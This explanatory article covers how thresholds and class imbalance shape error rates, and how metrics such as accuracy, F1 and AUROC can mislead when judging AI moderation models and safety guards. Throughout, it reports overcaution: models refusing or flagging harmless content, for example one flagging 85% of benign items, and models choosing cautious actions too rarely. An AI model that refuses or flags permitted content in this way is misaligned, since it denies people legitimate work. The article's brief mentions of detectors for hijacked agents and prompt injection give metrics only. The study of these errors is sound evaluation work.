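A program that learns from labelled examples also learns how common each class was among them. Suppose it estimates the probability that an item is positive and flags the item if this exceeds 50%. The odds that an item is positive are the prior odds, p / (1 − p), multiplied by how much likelier its score is in the positive class than in the negative one. For two curves of equal width, the program will flag items above

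t = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of positive items in the training data. The table shows the result for a separation of 2.

| Positive share in training | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 20% | 1.69 | 4.5% | 37.9% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 1.8% | 53.9% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90.3% |

When 1% of items are positive, the program misses nine out of ten of them because its training rewarded being right as often as possible. Its overall error rate is 0.95%, slightly lower than the 1% it would get by never flagging anything.

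If the program exposes its scores, the operator can undo this without retraining it. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) pointed out that a medical test with a continuous scale lets the doctor choose a cut-off to suit the costs, whereas a test with only two outcomes has fixed error rates. When the two errors have different costs, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

t = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm / (p × cost of a miss)] / d′

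where p is now the share of positive items in the traffic to be screened. If 1% of messages are harmful and a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the two ratios cancel and the best threshold is back at the midpoint.

Operators rarely know the curves, but they don't need them to set a threshold. To hold false alarms at 1%, an operator can score a large sample of known harmless messages and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. To measure the resulting miss rate, the operator also needs a sample of harmful messages.

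A misplaced threshold can hide a model's ability to tell classes apart. When Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B about 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, it answered "yes" every time and so scored 50%. But its preference for "yes" over "no" was stronger for the valid conclusion in 89% of pairs. A single new threshold, fitted on different logical structures from those used to test it, raised accuracy to 81%.

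Setting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, but it relied on knowing that exactly half of the conclusions were valid. An operator who doesn't know how common misuse is can't do the same. Corrections made without labels may also improve accuracy less than those fitted with labels. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026), offsets added without labels to the label scores of models that take speech as input raised accuracy in all ten conditions, by 1 to 14 percentage points, but achieved only 27% to 87% of the gain from a correction fitted with labels.

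### The prompt as a hidden threshold

A language model computes a score for every label it might give, but many users see only the label it outputs, so they can't directly adjust the threshold for choosing one label over another. Rewording the prompt can shift that threshold, often without their noticing.

Kotte's four prompts changed how often the models labelled the abortion tweets "against", which was the correct label for 67.5% of them. Mistral applied it to 43.9% of the tweets with the plain instruction, 37.1% with the safety prompt, 38.2% with the labelling-function prompt and 53.9% with brief reasoning. Qwen applied it more often with the safety prompt and less often with brief reasoning, so we can't tell from a prompt's wording whether it will raise or lower a given model's rate.

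Shares alone can't show whether a prompt moved the threshold or improved discrimination. Suppose Mistral had a separation of 1.5 with the safety prompt. Its share of 37.1% would then imply a miss rate of 48% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. Lowering the threshold would produce the 53.9% share with 29% misses and 18% false alarms. Raising the separation to about 2.2 would produce the same share with 24% misses and false alarms still at 7%. Only the higher separation would be a real improvement, because the lower threshold would reduce misses by adding false alarms.

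In Kotte's hate-speech results, brief reasoning reduced Zephyr's miss rate from 31.6% to 20.2%. If a lower threshold were the only cause, the false-alarm rate would have risen from 24% to about 36%, according to the signal-detection formulas. The share of tweets that Zephyr flagged implies that the rate was roughly 22%, so in this case reasoning made Zephyr better at telling hate speech from other tweets.

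Most prompt changes seem to have less effect. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's message. They counted an answered unsafe request as a miss and a refused safe one as a false alarm. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The average c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, fell from 0.55 to 0.30. At a separation of 2.4, about the study's average, that change in c would reduce misses from 26% to 18% and raise false alarms from 4% to 7%.

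Discrimination varied much less between prompts, and in no consistent direction. Making the instructions more explicit also moved the threshold but had no reliable effect on discrimination. The three most advanced models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, and refusing a request is a different task from labelling a message. Still, the result fits *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, a 2025 test in which political personas left overall accuracy on hate speech almost unchanged but shifted the share of items flagged by a few percentage points.

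Worked examples in a prompt can move the threshold much further. Villuri and colleagues found that four examples almost exactly balanced Qwen3-0.6B's margins and raised its accuracy to 82%, while largely preserving its ranking of the conclusions. They also cite earlier findings that models' answers shift with how often each label appears in the examples, which is the prompt's equivalent of class proportions in training.

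A prompt can also state the proportions. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. This changes the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge would raise the logarithm of the odds by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Six base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. After assistant training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. When the prompt named the human share first, the largest shift among the retested models fell from 10.65 to 5.61. Telling a model that misuse is rare will therefore probably make it flag less, but the operator has to measure how much less.

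The temperature setting, which controls the randomness of a model's output, is a poor substitute for a cut-off. Cacioli found that changing it altered measured discrimination as well as the threshold.

### Avoiding a label

A model that seldom answers "hate speech" may treat a post as hateful only when the evidence is strong, or it may underuse those particular words. Both look like a high threshold, and an auditor can't tell them apart by testing only one wording of the question.

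Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separated a high threshold for action from a preference for saying "no" by reversing the question. They described physical situations, such as a very dry room, and asked whether using a certain tool, such as a humidifier, was wise. A fixed rule determined the right answer. Of the 21 models whose thresholds they could estimate well, 18 said "yes" too rarely. The researchers then asked some of the models whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" now meant going ahead. A model with a high threshold for action should hold back under both wordings, while one that merely overuses "no" should hold back only under the first. In four of the 16 models tested this way, a preference for "no" accounted for nearly all of the apparent caution. The other 12 remained cautious after the researchers corrected for that preference.

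An auditor could do the same with a moderation model by asking in one run whether a post breaks the rules and in another whether it follows them. Replacing "hate speech" with a neutral code is riskier. When Villuri and colleagues used the letters A and B in place of meaningful labels, some larger models mixed up which letter stood for which answer. With one order of the options, a four-billion-parameter model ranked almost every pair the wrong way round.

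### Does alignment training cause it?

Kotte links his models' errors to social desirability, the tendency to give answers that seem acceptable instead of accurate ones. Alignment training, which uses examples and human preferences to make a model helpful and harmless, might also teach it to avoid harsh labels. If so, a model given the same texts and prompt should have a higher threshold for a harsh label after alignment training than before it, but should tell the classes apart about as well. The effect should shrink if developers leave the safety examples out of the training, or if the label is worded more mildly.

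A comparison of Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen can't test these predictions. The three differ in their base models, training data and alignment methods, any of which could explain a difference between them, and Kotte himself disclaims a causal conclusion. The base model alone can make a large difference. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), three models trained with the same preference method refused 31%, 40% and 89% of questions that an image couldn't answer. It is also unclear how cautious the alignment training made Kotte's models. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the Mistral version he used complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, and that the model's training procedure is not public.

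The explanation is also too flexible. Kotte suggests that one model may avoid a harmful label because it is unpleasant, while another overuses it so as not to seem permissive. Because this would explain both misses and false alarms, neither can count as evidence against it. A narrower version, in which models avoid the harshest labels most, fits his figures poorly. All three models had a threshold about one unit lower for "hate speech" than for "offensive", the milder label. That doesn't refute the narrower version, because the two datasets have different reference labels and a stricter or looser definition would also shift the threshold.

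Better-controlled studies find that alignment training can change the labels a model gives. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report a document accurately when its central claim conflicts with what they have learned to treat as true or acceptable. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with and without safety data, keeping everything else the same. Leaving out the safety data raised accurate reporting on safety topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, by 2.2 percentage points after the first stage of training and by 7.5 points after preference training.

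The problem persisted when models had to choose one of three labels for how a statement related to the document. On safety topics, the 19 open models were on average 33 percentage points less accurate for documents with conflicting claims than for matching documents with agreeable ones. On subjective topics, including politics, the gap was only 0.8 points. This small gap gives little support to the idea that alignment training made Kotte's models undercount opposition to abortion. However, the gap would not reflect a drift towards "neutral" that affected both versions of a document equally.

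Further training can change a model's discrimination as well as its threshold, for better or worse. Laubrock compared models with their base versions and found that further training reduced the average d′ for recognising AI-written text by 0.34 across six model families, but corrected several models' poor judgements of truth on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Villuri and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already answered "yes" almost every time, so alignment training can't have been the original source of that bias.

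Alignment training is a plausible cause of some skewed labels, especially on safety topics, but this is unproven for the stance results. A direct test would be to run each of Kotte's models and its base version on the same 280 tweets, with the same prompts, and report both error rates for "against".

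## What single scores hide when one class is rare

People who compare classifiers usually want a single score to rank them by. Any such score combines the two error rates by some rule, and different rules can rank the same classifiers differently. The table gives five common scores for four filters that each screened 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. Filter A, from the first example, has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%, and Filter D never flags anything.

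| Filter | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 99 | 98.6% | 79.5% | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.988 |
| B | 10 | 129 | 98.6% | 94.3% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.989 |
| C | 5 | 495 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.967 |
| D | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.985 |

Filter D has the highest accuracy, filter C has the highest balanced accuracy, and filter B comes first on all three versions of F1.

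### Accuracy

Filters A and B each make 139 errors, so both have an accuracy of 98.61%, although A misses four times as many harmful messages as B. Accuracy weights each rate by the size of its class, so when 1% of messages are harmful, a percentage point of specificity counts 99 times as much as a point of sensitivity. B's specificity is only 0.3 points lower than A's, but this cancels its 30-point advantage in sensitivity.

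Biswas (2016), in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, gave the general condition. Two tests have the same accuracy whenever

p / (1 − p) = (specificity of A − specificity of B) / (sensitivity of B − sensitivity of A)

where p is the prevalence. In one of Biswas's examples, 20% of people have a disease. One test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%, and the other has a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 95%. Both have an accuracy of 77%, but the second test flags 5% of sick people and 5% of healthy people, so its result gives no information about who is sick.

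Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for chance agreement, does give that useless test a score of zero. But very different tests can have the same kappa. At a prevalence of 20%, kappa is about 0.45 both for a test with 70% sensitivity and 82% specificity and for one with 99% sensitivity and 68% specificity.

Accuracy also changes with prevalence, even when a test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, took a standard blood test for prostate cancer with an estimated sensitivity of 21% and specificity of 91%. Its accuracy is 63% at a prevalence of 40%, their estimate for men aged 50, but 35% at a prevalence of 80%, their estimate for men aged 70. They also pointed out that researchers who recruit sick and healthy people separately choose the prevalence in their study. The accuracy they publish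 then partly depends on how many of each they recruited.

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's index

Balanced accuracy avoids this dependence by averaging the two rates without regard to the size of the classes. Youden's index, J, contains the same information on a different scale:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = sensitivity − false-alarm rate

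A filter that flags everything, nothing or a random selection has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 50%, however rare the positive class is. Both measures therefore improve on accuracy, and they show that filter D is useless.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommended using balanced accuracy to choose a "judge", a model that labels other models' answers, for example as breaking a safety rule or not. It described two judges tested on 1,000 answers, 83 of which broke the rules. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B had higher accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but judge A had higher balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues considered judge A better.

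Their reason is that they wanted to compare how often different models break the rules, which is a counting task. If a share x of a model's answers are violations, a judge will report a share of

y = sensitivity × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

When x differs between two models by some amount, y differs by J times that amount. A judge with a J of 0.6 therefore shrinks a true difference of 10 percentage points to 6. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. (The simulation drew both of a judge's rates at random between 0 and 1, so half the judges were worse than guessing.)

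Even for counting, a higher J isn't always better when violations are rare. Suppose that 1% of one chatbot's answers break a rule and 2% of another's do. Filter C would flag 5.9% and 6.8% of their answers, and filter A would flag 1.6% and 2.2%. The difference is larger with filter C, but its false alarms also make the counts noisier. Telling the two chatbots apart equally reliably would take nearly 40% more answers with filter C than with filter A.

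Equal weights for sensitivity and specificity are harder to defend when the goal is to find individual harmful messages. In the example, one percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to one message, while one point of specificity corresponds to 99. Filter C therefore ranks above filter B on J with five more hits and 366 more false alarms. Ranking by J treats one miss as equal to (1 − p) / p false alarms, which is 99 at a prevalence of 1% and 999 at 0.1%. Ranking by accuracy treats one miss as equal to one false alarm at any prevalence. Neither ratio is based on a judgement of how much harm each error does.

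Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to setting a threshold by maximising Youden's index because this assumes that sensitivity and specificity matter equally, which they say is almost never true in medicine. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a competition to detect early abnormal growths in the oesophagus. It warns that balanced accuracy can overstate a program's usefulness, since even a low false-alarm rate may produce more alarms than a clinic can handle.

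### F1 and its averages

The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision instead of specificity, so prevalence comes back in. In terms of the class-conditional rates,

F1 = 2 × p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + p + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

Filter A's F1 is 0.75 when half of the messages are harmful, 0.46 when 1% are, and 0.10 when 0.1% are, even though its two error rates stay the same. The ranking of the filters also changes. On a test set that is half harmful, filter C has the highest F1 (0.95), followed by B (0.94). At a prevalence of 1%, C has by far the lowest F1 of the three filters that flag anything. A developer who chose a filter by its F1 on a balanced test set could therefore pick the one with the worst F1 in real traffic.

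The drop comes from precision. A filter with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% has a precision of 99% on a balanced test set, but only 8.3% if one message in 1,000 is harmful. It then flags about eleven harmless messages for every harmful one it catches. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1, when checking academic papers for false references, has a precision of only 4.0% if 2% of references are false, so about 24 of every 25 references it flags are genuine. Ranking systems by precision, unlike ranking them by F1, gives the same order at every prevalence, because the order depends only on each system's ratio of sensitivity to false-alarm rate. A benchmark can therefore show which tool has the best precision without showing whether that precision is high enough for the tool to be usable.

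A second weakness of F1 is that it doesn't count correctly ignored items. If filter A also screened 90,000 obviously harmless messages and flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, but its F1 would still be 0.46. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) lists this among the score's flaws, but says F1 is reasonable for people who care about only one class. Someone searching an archive, for example, has little reason to count the irrelevant documents the search left out. A moderation filter is different because the people whose harmless messages it leaves alone also have a stake in how it performs.

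F1 also depends on which class the researcher calls positive. For the same decisions, filter A has an F1 of 0.46 if "harmful" is the positive class and 0.99 if "harmless" is. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures on whether a model with correct probabilities gets the best expected score, and on whether the measure either leaves out misclassification costs altogether or accounts for them properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both criteria. It remains common in AI safety. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that screen prompts and answers, defines both error rates but calls F1 a reliable indicator of whether safety judgements are correct.

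Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so it no longer matters which class is called positive. It still depends on prevalence, and it doesn't show whether a classifier's errors are mostly misses or mostly false alarms. In Kotte's tests, Zephyr had a macro-F1 of 0.63 on offensive language, with mostly misses, and Mistral had a similar 0.62 on hate speech, with mostly false alarms.

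Weighted F1 averages the same two scores, weighting each by the size of its class. When the positive class is rare, the negative class's F1 almost entirely determines the result. Filter D, which flags nothing, has a weighted F1 of 0.985. That is only 0.004 below filter B's score and well above that of filter C, which catches 95 of the 100 harmful messages.

### AUROC

The scores above describe a classifier at one threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, covers all of them. The curve plots sensitivity against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax, and the area under it equals the probability that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. For two normal curves of equal width,

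AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

| Separation (d′) | AUROC | Miss rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 5% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.92, a classifier misses nearly two-thirds of positive items when its operator can tolerate only 1% false alarms.

The mismatch arises because AUROC is an average taken mostly over thresholds that no operator would choose. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, expresses AUROC as one half plus the average of Youden's index over every share of items that the classifier could flag, from none to all. Flagging the top 1% of items counts as much as flagging the top 50% or 90%. If a platform's moderators can check only 2% of its messages, 98% of the weight falls on thresholds that flag more messages than they can check.

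AUROC can therefore favour the wrong system. In Baranovski's example, a lender ranks ten applicants, five of whom will repay, and can fund three loans. Two of the top three applicants will repay under a model with an AUROC of 0.80, while all three will repay under a model with an AUROC of 0.72. The first model scores higher because it ranks people well near the bottom of the list, where the lender makes no loans.

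Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, showed that a detector can have a high AUROC even when most of its alerts are false. They studied programs that check the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken it over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold that caught 80% of the attacks in its training data, and with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the mix of harmless sessions, some of which look more suspicious than others, moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. In the earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that also contained harmless examples, and at those shares even a poor detector can have high precision.

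Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC measures discrimination correctly at any prevalence, so it is not misleading when one class is rare. They recommend reporting it, but add that there is no value above which a model counts as useful. Many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve for rare classes, but they consider it a poor substitute because it depends on prevalence and has no clear interpretation. This defence of AUROC is sound, but relying on it becomes a problem when a developer is choosing a filter that will run at one strict threshold.

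The choice is safe if one classifier's curve lies above the other's everywhere, since it then has the higher sensitivity at every false-alarm rate. This is always the case when each classifier's scores for the two classes follow normal distributions of equal width. Real curves can cross. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compares safety classifiers that reason before answering with ones that answer directly. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but when false alarms were limited to 1%, a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it. Reasoning had pushed the model's scores towards 0 or 1 even when it was wrong, so a stricter threshold could no longer separate its mistakes from its correct answers. On one of the nine test sets, the reasoning version caught 97.4% of unsafe texts at its default threshold, with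 17.9% false alarms, but caught no unsafe texts at the 1% limit.

### A correct total from wrong labels

Some researchers skip per-item scores and check only whether a classifier gets the total right. Zephyr's results on hate speech show how a correct total can hide many errors. In Kotte's sample of 500 tweets, 43.0% were hateful, and with the plain instruction Zephyr labelled exactly 43.0% as hateful. It missed 31.6% of the 215 hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the other 285, which works out to 68 errors of each kind. These errors cancel in the total, but more than a quarter of the labels are wrong.

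The two kinds of error balance only when the true share of the positive class is

false-alarm rate / (false-alarm rate + miss rate)

For Zephyr this is 43%, which happens to be the share of hateful tweets in the sample. The formula for the reported share shows what the same error rates would produce in other samples.

| True share of hate speech | Share that Zephyr would report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 24% |
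| 5% | 26% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 43% | 43% |
| 80% | 60% |

On a platform where 5% of posts are hateful, Zephyr would report five times the true share. If a campaign then eliminated hate speech, the reported share would fall by only about two percentage points. This matters in practice because researchers often build test sets with far more hate speech than ordinary traffic contains.

Checking only the total can also lead a researcher to choose the worse prompt. With the plain instruction, Zephyr's two kinds of error cancelled, so the reported share matched the true one. Asking for brief reasoning made both errors rarer, but they no longer cancelled, and the reported share rose to 47.0%, four points too high.

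A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the total by solving the formula for the true share:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / J

With Zephyr's J of 0.445, a reported share of 26.1% becomes 5% after correction. Small mistakes in the error rates can change this result substantially. If the false-alarm rate were really two points lower, the corrected share would be about 9%. The error rates can't be worked out from the total, because infinitely many pairs of rates are compatible with it.

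### When a single score is enough

Collot and colleagues considered reporting sensitivity and specificity side by side, but objected that this leaves the winner unclear when one judge has better sensitivity and another has better specificity. Developers do have to choose one system, but the choice then depends on how many false alarms a hit is worth. A standard score assumes a value for this ratio that the developer may never have considered. Filter B beats filter A if a hit is worth more than one false alarm, while filter C beats filter B only if a hit is worth more than about 73.

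If one system has both a lower miss rate and a lower false-alarm rate than another, there is no need to weigh misses against false alarms. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 will all rank the two systems in the same order on the same test set, so a developer can use whichever is convenient. Youden's J is a reasonable choice for comparing how common a behaviour is in different models, as long as false alarms don't dominate the counts.

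A single error rate is also enough to compare classifiers once the operator has fixed the other. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of programs that detect hidden instructions to language models, reports sensitivity at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Two detectors compared at the 1% rate differ only in the share of hidden instructions they miss. Van Calster and colleagues see no basis in decision theory for fixing a minimum sensitivity or specificity, because the acceptable level depends on prevalence and on the other rate. But a platform with a fixed number of moderators can review only a limited number of alarms, and it can calculate the corresponding false-alarm rate from its own traffic.

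If the operator can say how many false alarms one hit is worth, the score can include that ratio. Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which is the number of hits minus the weighted number of false alarms, all divided by the number of items. The weight is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a hit. If one hit is worth nine false alarms, the filters' net benefits per 10,000 messages are equivalent to 49 hits for A, 76 for B, 40 for C and none for D. Filter B is clearly the best at this ratio, and anyone who disagrees with the ratio can recalculate the scores with a different one.

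Any single score should appear with the number of misses and false alarms, the size of each class and the threshold, so that readers can redo the calculation. Collot and colleagues advise checking the error rates for each class alongside balanced accuracy. A precision figure should also state the prevalence it assumes, preferably one close to that of real traffic. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) does this for detectors of AI-generated images. At a prevalence of 1%, it reports a precision of 13% for a combination of several detectors and 57% for one detector alone. The combination raises 9.4 times as many false alarms, and these figures imply that it catches only about 6% more AI-generated images.

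*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests models that try to predict unethical behaviour, pairs the miss rate with precision at a prevalence of 8%, an estimate of the share of malicious queries in real use. It counts a model as informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and has a precision of at least 70%. A model that just meets both limits has a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. With the same error rates, its precision would be under 3% if only one query in 1,000 were malicious.

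## Misses and false alarms in AI moderation and misuse classifiers

Stance results can't show whether classifiers that look for harmful content also have unequal error rates, so researchers have tested two kinds of these classifiers directly. They tested general-purpose language models prompted to act as moderators, and guards, which are models trained specifically to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Large gaps between the rates of misses and false alarms are common in both kinds, but some classifiers miss harmful content at a higher rate than they flag harmless content, while others do the reverse.

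### Opposite errors on the same items

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven existing safety benchmarks into one test in which a model either flags an item or does not. The benchmarks include unsafe answers to questions, toxic remarks about social groups, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Hu drew about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful, and gave every model the same items.

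The table shows average error rates for ten of the models, with the four guards at the bottom. The accuracy columns are calculated from the two error rates, first for a test set in which half the items are harmful and then for traffic in which 1% are.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Accuracy, 50% harmful | Accuracy, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 85% | 94% |
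| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 79% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 75% | 60% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 68% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 54% | 16% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 88% | 87% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 82% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 80% | 95% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 73% | 96% |

(The guards' averages leave out one benchmark, on everyday moral judgements, because guards are not built for that task.)

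Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Llama flagged a remark about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo missed a slur-free statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

On a balanced test set, Gemma has an accuracy of 83% and OLMo 68%. When 1% of items are harmful, OLMo's accuracy is 90% and Gemma's is 73%, although OLMo misses seven times as much harmful content as Gemma. ShieldGemma then has the highest accuracy in the table, even though it misses half of all harmful items. The calculation keeps each error rate fixed, and real traffic probably contains easier harmless messages than these benchmarks do, so the exact percentages matter less than the change in ranking.

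Hu also compared the models by expected cost:

cost = (1 − p) × false-alarm rate + p × λ × miss rate

Here p is the prevalence and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. If the two errors are equally bad, OLMo has the lowest loss of the open general-purpose models when at most 5% of content is harmful. But a filter that never flags anything has an even lower loss. At a prevalence of 1%, its loss is 0.01 and OLMo's is 0.10.

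When 1% of content is harmful, flagging nothing has a lower expected loss than using either OLMo or Gemma until λ, the badness of a miss relative to a false alarm, reaches about 21. OLMo has the lowest expected loss of the three options when λ is between about 21 and 37, and Gemma has the lowest above that. GPT-4.1 mini, which Hu tested for reference, has lower rates of both errors than OLMo, so it outperforms OLMo at any prevalence and any λ.

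Measures of confidence can also hide the gap between the two error rates. Hu checked how closely each model's stated probability matched how often it was right. OLMo had the smallest average mismatch of the five ranked models but also the highest miss rate. Its mismatch was 0.06 on harmless items and 0.31 on harmful ones, while Llama's was 0.73 on harmless items and 0.03 on harmful ones.

OLMo's confidence also did not reliably identify the items it had got wrong. Hu set aside the half of the items that each model was least sure about, as if for human review. OLMo's error rate fell only from 32% on all items to 25% on the rest, while that of Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, fell from 14% to 4%. Sending a moderator the cases a filter is unsure about therefore does little to correct a filter that is confidently wrong about harmful content.

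### How firmly a lean belongs to a model

Llama flags more content than OLMo, but part of the difference comes from the letters used to label the answers. Hu's prompt offered (A) for flagging an item and (B) for leaving it alone. In a further test of four models on three benchmarks, Hu swapped the letters and changed nothing else. Llama was evidently biased toward the letter (A). After the swap, its average false-alarm rate on those benchmarks fell from 88% to 37%, while its average miss rate rose only from 7% to 11%.

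OLMo seems to favour the answer labelled (B). On everyday moral judgements, swapping the letters raised the share of harmless items it flagged from 3% to 73% and cut the share of harmful items it missed from 80% to 2%. Its lean toward misses or false alarms also reversed on a second benchmark, and Gemma's reversed on two. Rewording the instructions while keeping the letters in place had less effect, reversing one lean out of twelve. The main results come from one arrangement of the letters, so they compare the models under identical conditions but don't show what error rates to expect from the same model with a different prompt.

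Four of the six open general-purpose models also made more false alarms than misses on some benchmarks and more misses than false alarms on others. Mistral flagged 61% of harmless statements about social groups and missed none of the toxic ones. On BeaverTails, a set of questions with answers, it flagged 22% of harmless items and missed 38% of harmful ones. OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails, but on the Aegis benchmark it flagged 41% of harmless items and missed 21% of harmful ones. Each rate is based on about 100 items, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance, but the gaps for Mistral and OLMo are much too large to explain that way.

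Faults in the labels may also explain some of the apparent errors on Aegis. Hu had two newer language models relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks. Their agreement with the reference labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.8 for every benchmark except Aegis, where it was 0.61 for one model and 0.68 for the other.

Kotte tested two of the same model families on hate speech, which allows a rough check across studies. Mistral flagged 60% of Kotte's harmless tweets and missed 5% of the hateful ones, almost the same as its rates on Hu's statements about social groups. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 53% of the harmless tweets and missed 6.5% of the hateful ones, but its corresponding rates on Hu's statements were 12% and 28%. Both tests concern hostility towards groups of people, but they use different texts, reference labels and prompts, and these differences were enough to change Qwen's main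 error from false alarms to misses.

### Guards on specialist questions

In Hu's test, the four guards, which are models used only for moderation, raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models (4% to 19%, compared with an average of 33%), but two of them missed more than a third of the harmful items. ShieldGemma missed some harmful items because its rules cover only four types of harm.

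In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on harm that takes specialist knowledge to recognise. One prompt was a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so obscuring it hides the risk. They had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around technical terms from finance, medicine and law, and harmless ones from Wikipedia articles on the same terms. They compared the results with averages over existing public benchmarks.

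| Guard | False alarms, specialist | Misses, specialist | False alarms, public | Misses, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 0.1% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 38.4% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 1.3% | 47.5% | 12.8% | 29.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.3% | 41.8% | 5.6% | 26.8% |
| WildGuard | 3.2% | 24.7% | 17.6% | 7.7% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 6.7% | 21.9% | 28.0% | 16.2% |
| ExpGuard | 2.4% | 10.5% | 14.8% | 8.2% |

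All eight guards that Choi and colleagues tested on specialist prompts, including two earlier versions of Llama Guard, had a higher miss rate than false-alarm rate. On the public benchmarks, three of the eight (WildGuard, Aegis-Guard Defensive and the researchers' own ExpGuard) had a higher false-alarm rate than miss rate.

The design of the test probably explains much of this reversal. Choi and colleagues wanted to expose missed harm, so they hid harmful requests in jargon, while their harmless prompts are questions that an encyclopedia could answer. XSTest, one of the public benchmarks, has harmless prompts designed to provoke false alarms. A guard will seem to miss too much if a test's harmful items are difficult, and to flag too much if its harmless items are. A buyer therefore has to check which class contains the difficult cases, and whether real traffic is similar, before judging whether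 a guard tends toward misses or false alarms.

ExpGuard's low miss rate may partly reflect its training on nearly 20,000 specialist examples made in much the same way as the test. Without them, its F1 on specialist prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, barely above WildGuard's 84.4%. Several of the paper's authors who had worked in banking checked the financial labels. The medical and legal labels had no such expert check and rest on agreement between language models.

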